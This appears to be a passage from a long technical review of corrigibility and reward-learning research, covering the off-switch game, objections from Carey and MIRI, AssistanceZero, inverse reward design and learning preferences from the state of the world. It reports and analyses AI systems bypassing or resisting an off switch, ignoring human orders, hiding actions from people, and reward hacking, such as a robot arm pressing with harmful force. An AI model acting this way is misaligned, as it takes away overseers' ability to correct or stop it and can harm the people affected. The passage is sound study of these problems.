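Suppose the action is worth +5 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4. Waiting is worth 3.0, because the human allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one. The difference of 1.6 is the expected harm that the human prevents.

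People make mistakes, of course. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

3.0 × (1 − e) − 1.6 × e = 3 − 4.6e

This is more than 1.4 as long as e is below about 0.35. At e = 0.5 the human's choice is no better than a coin flip, and waiting is worth 0.7, half as much as acting. The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on U. It would have no reason to wait if the switch were triggered at random.

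The robot tolerates fewer human mistakes as it becomes more confident that the action is good. Suppose the action is worth +5 with probability 0.95 and −4 otherwise, and the human errs with probability e. Acting is then worth 4.55 and waiting is worth 4.75 − 4.95e, so the robot stops deferring once the human errs more than about 4% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good will bypass any human who might make a mistake. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

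The paper itself uses the Boltzmann model for mistakes, so the human errs less often when more is at stake. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, waiting is worth 2.95 at β = 1 but only 1.23 at β = 0.1, which is less than acting. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

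The slope measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. Greater uncertainty and a more discerning human both favour waiting. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it just as often but at random.

A designer can't get around this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what the human wants doesn't know which action to propose. In simulations, the game's value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty lowered the value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

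Several later papers relaxed the game's assumptions. Wängberg and colleagues reworked it as a game of incomplete information in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), partly to allow for human errors that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave examined the role of the robot's uncertainty and pointed out that asking the human must not reduce the payoff. If interrupting the human reduces the payoff by 2 in the example above, waiting is worth 1.0 and the robot should act.

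### Should robots be obedient?

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that learns about the reward from the human's orders. At each step, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the reward parameters θ from the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate.

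If the second robot has the right model and averages properly over its uncertainty, it does at least as well as the obedient one. It does better whenever the human isn't perfectly rational, because it can recognise some orders as mistakes. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. The robot has more to gain in the long run from disobeying an erratic human, but it also takes longer to learn what that human wants.

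These results depend on the robot having the right model, and Milli and colleagues used simulations with ten actions to test what happens when it doesn't. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the right model, and still did better than blind obedience. A robot whose model left out features that the human cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than blind obedience. For example, a robot whose model of cooking covers speed and taste but not allergies would treat an order to throw away a tasty meal as a mistake, however often the human repeated it.

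The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the θ that makes the orders most probable without using a prior, is simpler than the theoretically optimal estimate and turned out to be safer. A robot that uses it will obey the first order it receives, as long as some possible θ would make that order the best choice. The robot also behaves the same if the designer has chosen the wrong β, since changing β rescales the estimated θ without changing which action is best.

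The first of these properties gives the robot a way to test its model. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one it calculates what it would have done if that were the only order it had ever received. If these actions often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when its model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

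### Carey's sign error

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) made a stronger objection about wrong models. It argued that the off-switch theorem holds only if the system's prior and reward function are correct, but people need an off switch most when a system has a fault nobody anticipated. Carey's research had funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had introduced the idea of corrigibility in 2015.

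In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is always worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 when θ is 0 and −50 when θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot chooses the risky action whatever the human says about θ, even though it is still uncertain about θ.

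When the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time, the human loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can expect a net loss no matter what orders they give. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. If the programmer instead hard-codes the robot to stop when told to, the human can ask for the safe action and then shut down any robot that does something else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can plan a route that avoids the button, the faulty version will do so.

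Carey also found a weakness in Milli's test. If a robot's software records a good action and a bad one under the same label, the robot will appear to predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test and then carry out the bad action from then on. Carey wanted the robot to have a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system was wrong. He also wanted the robot to have no incentive to remove the module. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

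One reply is to use a broader prior. In an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell argued that a well-designed system should never be completely certain of something false about human preferences. He added that if the prior leaves out the exact truth but includes something very close to it, the person still gets nearly everything they wanted, which is probably much more than they would have achieved alone. This is a reasonable answer when a designer has left out a possibility, but it doesn't help with Carey's robot, whose prior over θ is correct and whose fault is a bug elsewhere in the code.

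### Fully updated deference

MIRI's own objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference, applies even without a bug. The off-switch paper had acknowledged that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in the game, and the objection starts from this limitation. Suppose the robot in the worked example can disable the switch, watch the person for a while and find out whether the action is worth +5 or −4. It then acts only in the good case, for an average of 3.0. This is as good as deferring to a perfect human and better than deferring to one who makes mistakes. Once the robot has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

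This may be harmless if the robot's final estimate of the reward is right, but it is dangerous if the robot misinterprets the evidence. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a machine that will fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain about the colour, so it has some reason to listen to people. But it could ask them the colour, ignore their objections to the paperclips and carry on.

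Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't help either. A robot that can never learn more about the reward does best by maximising the average of the possible rewards, which amounts to having a fixed goal again.

Russell had two main replies. First, "keep watching" is itself an action, so the off-switch analysis applies to it too. If the robot isn't sure that people would let it keep watching, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it should ask. If watching is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem. Second, the paperclip machine has an absurd prior, which gives zero probability to everything except paperclips in various colours. A machine with a reasonable prior would be cautious, ask permission and gradually converge on what people want.

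Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thought that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values. A perfect rule, he said, would produce a machine that does the right thing but still wouldn't let anyone switch it off.

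Some defenders of assistance games accept that last point and don't find it troubling. A machine with a correct model and a long future could reasonably spend centuries checking a single fact about the reward before doing anything irreversible. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and others including Dragan and Russell, makes a different case for the framework. Because a single policy both learns the reward and acts on it, behaviour such as asking questions emerges without a designer adding it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, summarises this argument. Neither lengthy checking nor asking questions helps if the machine's model is wrong.

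Both sides agree that a machine with a confident but wrong estimate will resist correction, but disagree about how likely such a machine is. Russell's replies deal well with the paperclip example but less well with the general worry. A broad prior keeps the designer from ruling out the truth at the start, but the machine also needs a model of human behavior to interpret what people do. If that model is wrong, more evidence can make the machine more confident in the wrong answer.

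### When the machine knows things the human doesn't

The human in the original off-switch game knows exactly how good the action is. Garber and colleagues, who were at CHAI with Russell, gave each player some information that the other lacks. In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has is "legacy" or "modern". All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

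| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best strategy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. Both do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that a question means modern code, and again agrees only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational human and a shared goal, the best assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

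Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything the assistant knows. But giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. In some games, letting the assistant send one more possible message also takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring, although an assistant that can communicate everything it knows can always defer.

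In these games the human is better off when the assistant doesn't ask, so the assistant isn't acting against the human's interests. The results still pose a problem for oversight, because a person who sees an assistant bypass the switch can't easily tell whether it has useful information or the wrong reward function. Garber and colleagues study one-step games with a rational human and no penalty for asking, so they leave open what happens in longer interactions with ordinary people.

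### Why assistance games stayed small

For almost a decade, researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings. Typical examples had about ten or fewer possible rewards and a small two-dimensional grid where the human might collect lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Planning under uncertainty about the reward quickly becomes intractable, and assistance games, unlike RLHF, require an accurate model of how people respond to the robot.

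Lawrence Chan ran into the first problem as an intern at CHAI in 2017. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026), he recalls that he and Hadfield-Menell wanted to drop the assumption that people know their own reward function. Someone who has never eaten durian, for example, can't say whether they like it. Without that assumption, the robot has to track what the person believes about their own tastes, which requires a probability distribution over probability distributions. The standard solvers of the time worked poorly on this, so Chan trained a neural network by reinforcement learning instead. The paper he eventually published with Hadfield-Menell and Dragan in 2019 covered only a simple problem of repeated choices.

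Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and that the theory was not very fruitful either. By 2022, the default was RLHF, in which no human acts alongside the machine. Astral Codex Ten points out that neural network training also has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about the reward. Training selects a network that behaves well on the training examples, and many different networks do, including some that don't represent uncertainty about human goals. Russell answered that this difficulty is specific to deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with explicit search.

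### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, built a system of roughly that kind. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten types of block including air. There are more than 20,000 possible actions and over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 point each time either does so incorrectly.

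They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It could easily build a house when given the plan, but without the plan it learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so the clearest training signal was to stop placing them. The human's actions also affected the shared reward, which made it harder to determine which of the algorithm's own actions had helped.

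AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that uses a neural network to suggest moves and then searches ahead through their consequences. This works in Go because the program has the rules and can determine who has won. An assistant isn't told the person's goal or what they will do next, so AssistanceZero's network also learns to predict the reward for each action and the person's next action. The search uses these predictions to compare possible plans.

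To measure the results, Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with a simulated human, trained to imitate real players, on houses that the assistant had not seen in training:

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the most tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
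| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human completed more of the house with 21% fewer actions. In a study with real players, people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help. They rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, using a process modelled on the early stages of chatbot training, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. For these later comparisons, the best human model combined imitation with search, so that it both resembled real players and planned ahead.

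The assistant also learned from corrections without being specifically trained to do so. In one case, it built the walls too high. The player removed a single block, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. As in the off-switch game, but in a much larger setting, the assistant treats a person's objection as evidence about the goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a similar method could replace RLHF for language models. Their experiment is good evidence that size alone doesn't rule out assistance games. It bears less on Carey's and MIRI's objections, which depend on conditions absent from the Minecraft experiment. The reward is an exact count of correct blocks, and the training houses come from the same collection as the test houses, so the assistant's initial assumptions about what people might want are roughly correct. There is no comparable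 collection of everything a person might want from a chatbot.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which a human and an assistant interact many times and only the human can see the relevant facts. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless two complexity classes, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) covers a narrower class of games, in which a single human action can resolve all of the robot's uncertainty. A robot can solve these games exactly, and quickly enough to use the solution while working with a person.

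## Inverse reward design and reading preferences from the state of a room

In an assistance game, the robot learns what a person wants from the person's actions. Robot designers usually take the simpler approach of writing a reward function, watching how the robot behaves in a few test environments and adjusting the numbers until the behaviour looks right. The resulting function is a proxy reward, which may differ from what the designers want. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust can score well by ejecting the dust and collecting it again.

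Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it is given as evidence about the true reward. In their example, a designer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She gives it a penalty for grass and tests it until it behaves. Later the robot meets lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and drives in. A reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same test results, because the test environment had no lava. The robot should therefore be uncertain what Alice thinks of lava, even though it knows roughly what she thinks of grass.

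### From the proxy to the true reward

Inverse reward design (IRD) starts by asking what the proxy made the robot do in training. The reward of a path is again w·φ, where φ lists the path's features and w gives their weights. Let φ̃ be the average features of the paths that the proxy produces in the training environment. If Alice's true weights are w, those paths are worth w·φ̃ to her. IRD assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational in choosing a proxy, so she is more likely to write one that leads to valuable behaviour in training:

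P(proxy | w) = exp(β × w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w)

Z(w) = the sum of exp(β × w·φᵢ) over every proxy i that she could have written

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the robot's updated probabilities for the true weights:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | w) × P(w)

Suppose the training environment has a short route over grass, with a travel cost of 0.4, and a long route over dirt, with a travel cost of 0.8. Alice can write a proxy that sends the robot over either route, and she writes the one for dirt. If damage to the grass adds a cost of 1.0 for her, the dirt route is better by 0.6, and at β = 5 she writes this proxy with probability 95%. If she doesn't mind the damage, the dirt route is worse by 0.4, and she writes this proxy by mistake 12% of the time. A robot that started with even odds now assigns a probability of 89% to her minding the damage.

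Adding lava to the list of features changes none of these numbers. Neither route contains lava, so its weight is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula. Unless the prior links lava to grass, the robot's probabilities for the value of lava do not change.

The difficult part is computing Z, which stops the software from favouring a reward function merely because it gives every behaviour a high score. Z has two terms in the example, but a real designer can choose from infinitely many proxies, and the software has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behaviour it produces. It also needs a different Z for every candidate w.

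Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies, plans with each and adds up the results. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the paths the robot could take, which turns the problem into maximum entropy IRL. In effect, the robot follows the proxy in the training environment, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and infers what the person wanted. The more skilled the robot assumes Alice is at reward design, the more demonstrations it counts.

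### Lavaland

They tested both approximations in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the easier versions, the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain. One version tested for side effects, with lava that the proxy ignored. Another tested for reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that takes the proxy literally may head for the lava. The IRD robot accounts for the fact that a reward based on either set would have worked equally well in training, so it goes to a target that both sets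 detect.

In the harder versions, the robot had no lava sensor. Each cell produced 50 numbers, and lava's numbers followed a different pattern from those of familiar terrain. The designer meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One proxy was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. The other classified each cell as one of the three and assigned the reward for that terrain. Both proxies gave lava an arbitrary score.

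The IRD robot reliably avoided lava in the easier versions, and the pattern was similar with the linear proxy. The paper shows the failure rates in a bar chart without giving the figures. Every method did worse with the classifier, because a single lava cell labelled as a target can attract the robot.

These results show that the inference works, but Lavaland doesn't show the drawbacks of caution. Lava is the only unfamiliar terrain, it is always bad, and the score counts nothing else, so a robot loses nothing in this test by avoiding everything new. The experiment also involved no human designers, so it doesn't test whether people choose proxies in the way the formula assumes.

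### Why uncertainty doesn't make a robot cautious

The IRD robot stayed out of the lava partly because of how it planned. Suppose a path through two lava cells has a travel cost of 0.4 and a detour costs 0.8. Lava was absent in training, so its value per cell is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1:

| Value of each lava cell | Path through lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
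| +1 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Worst case | −2.4 | −0.8 |

A planner that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, as it would if it took the proxy literally and scored lava at 0. A planner with the same beliefs that guards against the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in an appendix that maximising the average over many reward functions is the same as maximising one reward function with the average weights, so the uncertainty does not affect the plan. In this example, the expected-reward planner would take the detour only if its average estimate for lava were below −0.2 per cell. The designer would have to specify in advance that unfamiliar things tend to be bad.

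Uncertainty does affect an expected-reward planner if the planner can get more information. If Alice would tell the robot the value of lava, the robot would cross in two of the three cases and take the detour in the other, for an average of (1.6 − 0.4 − 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 0.13. That is 0.53 better than crossing without asking, so asking is worthwhile as long as it reduces the reward by less than 0.53. The robot in the off-switch game defers for the same reason.

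Lavaland's robot couldn't ask questions, so it used worst-case planning. It sampled reward functions from the posterior and looked for the path with the best worst-case score. Finding the worst case separately at each step worked better than finding it for the whole path, because the whole-path method requires the sample to include a single reward function that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

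Worst-case planning also depends on which behaviour the designer gives a reward of zero. An ordinary planner's choice depends only on the differences between rewards, so the designer could also measure every reward relative to the path through lava. That path then scores 0 in every case, and the detour scores +1.6, −0.4 or −2.4. The detour's worst case is now −2.4, against 0 for the lava, so a robot that plans for the worst case drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by giving the average features from training a score of zero, which makes familiar behaviour the default. They expected the best reference point to vary with the situation.

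Caution can also make a robot miss rewards, because a robot that avoids lava for being unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If each lava cell in the example had been worth +1, the detour would have lost 2.4 in reward. The loss can grow with the range of values that the robot considers possible. If a new kind of terrain might be worth −100 per cell, the robot will give up 200 in reward to avoid two cells of it. Outside a grid, almost everything is new in some respect, so a robot like this might do very little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the posterior would be more useful for deciding what to ask the designer next.

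### Asking about rewards that Alice would never choose

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed a way to ask the designer about her preferences. Ordinary IRD uses only her final proxy reward, so it learns which behaviour she likes best in training but little about how she ranks the others.

In their example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The assistant first picks a $6 flight with a layover, so she adds a penalty for layovers. It then picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best one available, and she stops there. She has forgotten about overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one because it is cheap.

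Active IRD would have asked Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't normally buy either, but choosing the $8 flight shows that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight. The software selects the question with the highest expected information gain. Because she chooses from a short list, Z has only a few terms and is easy to calculate.

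Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated flight shopping and on a grid with 20 hot and cold objects. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in environments that were not part of training. Even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions lowered it further. Questions about simple linear rewards were also enough to learn a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. The simulated designer followed the same Boltzmann formula that was built into the software, with the same β, so the task was easier than it would be with real people.

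It also can't learn the value of something that never appears in training, so it would not have helped with lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addressed this gap by searching for new environments in which the current proxy leads to high regret. Robotics experts confirmed that these environments produced undesirable behaviour. The search still needs a realistic source of environments, and it won't find the lava problem if none of them contains lava.

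### A separate reward for each environment

Designers often find that a change which fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used IRD to make this work easier. The designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the software treats each as independent evidence about one true reward:

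P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, environment 2) × …

If the first proxy makes one hypothesis four times as likely as another, and the second makes it half as likely, the combined odds are 2 to 1 in its favour. The robot then maximises expected reward, which ignores the remaining uncertainty, but the aim was to combine evidence about familiar features, not to avoid unfamiliar ones.

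Unlike the other IRD experiments, this one used real people. Thirty designed rewards for grid worlds, and 60 designed them for a simulated seven-jointed arm moving around a person, a table and a vase. They adjusted the weights with sliders until the robot's path matched one on the screen. Averaged over the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all of them, led to 69.8% lower regret in new environments, and was easier according to the participants. Some of the improvement might have come from the Bayesian inference alone, so Ratner and colleagues applied similar inference to the single-reward method. Separate rewards still gave significantly lower regret.

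Follow-up studies on grids found that the advantage shrinks under some conditions. When every environment contained all five types of terrain, the two methods did about equally well, because the designer had to consider every trade-off each time. With only two types per environment, the task was easy with either method. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants also saw the path they were supposed to produce, while a real designer has to decide what good behaviour looks like.

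### The vase and the house of cards

All these methods rely on a designer to write something down. But people rarely think to mention things that are already as they should be, such as clean floors and unbroken vases. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, suggested that the robot could learn these preferences from the state of the room, because people have already arranged it to suit themselves.

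*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) illustrates this with an elaborate house of cards. A visitor who sees one will take care not to knock it over, even if they have never seen one before. This care can't come from an evolved rule about houses of cards either, since our ancestors didn't encounter them. The visitor knows that cards don't stack themselves, so someone must have put in a lot of effort and presumably cares about the result.

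In the 2019 paper's example, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest route goes through a vase. Her instruction doesn't mention the vase. But Alice has been walking around this room for some time, and if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now.

To turn this into a calculation, the software adds up the probabilities of every past that could have led to the present state s₀:

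P(s₀ | θ) = the sum of P(past | θ) over all pasts that end in s₀

As before, θ stands for the weights of Alice's reward function, and the Boltzmann model gives the probability of each of her past actions. Suppose that on each trip across the room, Alice has a 50% chance of breaking the vase if she is indifferent to it and a 1% chance if she is careful. After ten trips, the vase is still intact with probability 0.1% if she is indifferent and 90% if she is careful. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact is therefore 99.9% sure that she is careful. After one trip, it would be only 66% sure. If the vase stands somewhere Alice never goes, it survives either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she is careful.

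Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), finds the reward parameters θ that make the present state most likely and adds this inferred reward to a multiple of the stated one. Shah and colleagues compared it with two ways of discouraging side effects. One penalises any change to the room's features. The other, relative reachability, penalises actions that make some states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

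| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Picking apples without instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, and the instructions mention it | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
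| Train needs batteries, and the instructions omit it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that penalised any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. Penalties of this kind also discourage changes that people want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot that buys coffee instead of making it, to avoid an "impact" on the water and the coffee machine. RLSP can tell wanted changes from unwanted ones. It inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the other battery. It also inferred, wrongly, that she disliked batteries, since the evidence fitted both explanations.

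In the last test, the robot broke the vase when RLSP was given Alice's starting point, because she would never have gone near the vase from there. When RLSP considered every possible starting point instead, some of her routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The results also depend on how long the software assumes Alice has been in the room. If the assumed time is too short, the state of the room reveals little about her preferences. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone but may miss what she wants done. For example, if she has picked two apples in an assumed 100 steps, the robot may infer that she doesn't care much about apples.

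The 2019 version needed hand-written features and a complete model of how the room works. If the model omitted the fact that dust settles by itself, the software could infer from a dusty vase that Alice likes dust. It also assumed that one person was responsible for the state of the room. RLSP would learn nothing about things that suit people but that nobody arranged, such as the oxygen in the air. A messy room may just mean that its owner is busy, so the inferred reward can conflict with an instruction to tidy up. Shah and Krasheninnikov thought the robot should ideally ask in such cases, but their software added the two rewards together.

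### Simulating the past with neural networks

RLSP has to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in small grids. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which Dragan and Abbeel co-wrote, samples likely pasts instead. One neural network predicts the action that led to the present state, and another predicts the state before that action. The software alternates between them to work backwards step by step. It then simulates forwards from the earliest state it reached, acting according to its current reward estimate. It raises the reward for features that are more common in the backward runs and lowers it for those more common in the forward runs. If the vase is intact in the backward runs but breaks in the forward ones, the estimate shifts towards keeping it intact.

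They tested this method, Deep RLSP, on simulated robots. A two-legged "cheetah" trained on the true reward for running forward scored 13,236. Given ten snapshots of that cheetah but not the reward, Deep RLSP trained another that scored 6,917. A much simpler method, which rewards the robot for resembling the average snapshot, scored 6,245. The simple method did much better at running backward, scoring 12,829 to Deep RLSP's 7,917, but it couldn't balance a pendulum, where it scored 3 out of 1,000 and Deep RLSP scored 335.

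The full algorithm was more useful for skills that are hard to describe in a reward function. From a single snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance and hop slowly forward, though it sometimes fell over. The snapshots included the speed of each joint, which made the task easier than working from a photograph. Lindner and colleagues found it hard to train networks that simulate the past accurately, so they could simulate only about ten steps back.

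In these experiments, unlike in the house of cards example, the "person" whose goal the software inferred was another copy of the same robot, trained by reinforcement learning, and the snapshots came from the middle of the task. The results show that a single state can contain a lot of information about a goal, but not that the method can recognise what people value in a real room.

### Once a language model knows about the cards

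In her 2024 talk, Dragan described a problem that used to worry her, in which a robot told to clean up a room finds a beautifully built house of cards there. Around 2015, she didn't see how the robot could work out that cleaning up didn't include the cards. By 2024, she could describe the situation to Gemini, Google's language model, and it would answer that the person probably cared about them.

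Her concern then shifted from the machine's knowledge to its training objective. A language model may be able to predict that people would object to something, but "that's not the optimization target we give it". In RLHF, the reward model can be wrong about things that the language model gets right.

Dragan thought that asking a language model what people want and using its answers as the reward was promising, but that the answers were too unreliable. In one example, a model was asked whether to make people merely believe they were happy if making them better off was too costly. It answered no when asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when asked for only a yes or no. A reward built from such answers would depend on how the developer phrased the question.

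Better knowledge of people's preferences can also make the remaining failures harder to catch, because a system that pursues the wrong goal and can predict people's objections has a reason to hide its actions. A robot that clears away the cards because it mistakenly believes people want that has no such reason, so someone will probably see the mistake and correct it.

Dragan didn't think language models had solved the lava problem, because training can't cover everything a system might later encounter. Her example, which she admitted sounded like science fiction, was a system that learns to maximise how happy its users feel. Years later, new technology makes it possible to give people a falsely rosy view of the world, which training never penalised because it wasn't possible then. She still recommended keeping a range of possible reward functions instead of settling on one. This helps when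 the feedback leaves a question open, but not when it is systematically biased.

### Caution about untested rewards in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods for language models resemble IRD in their caution but don't try to infer what a designer meant. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) analyses a penalty on answers that look unlike the model's earlier fine-tuning data:

adjusted reward = estimated reward − η × distance from the average fine-tuning example

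The training penalizes distance from the average of the fine-tuning data, and distance counts for more in directions where the examples vary little. The penalty comes from a worst-case calculation over reward functions that roughly agree on that data, and the parameter η sets how cautious the training is. This approach is close to the planner that worked best in Lavaland.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar pessimism to best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a reward model picks the best. Its theoretical analysis assumes that the reward model is wrong only about features absent from its training data, and that those features don't affect the true reward. In Lavaland, this would mean that lava is worth exactly 0 and the danger is a reward model that scores it as treasure. IRD makes the weaker assumption that lava's value is unknown. *Uncertainty-Aware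 Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever models and human judges are uncertain, instead of trying to recover the true reward.

Language models now do part of Alice's job too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot on it, examines the result and revises the function. (The paper abbreviates iterative reward design to IRD, but it is a different method from inverse reward design.) These rewards typically produce much higher scores than human-written ones, but the behaviour can be strange or harmful. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of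 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both co-wrote the paper. But there is other evidence that a high score doesn't require natural movement, since a robot can earn a comparable one by hopping backwards.

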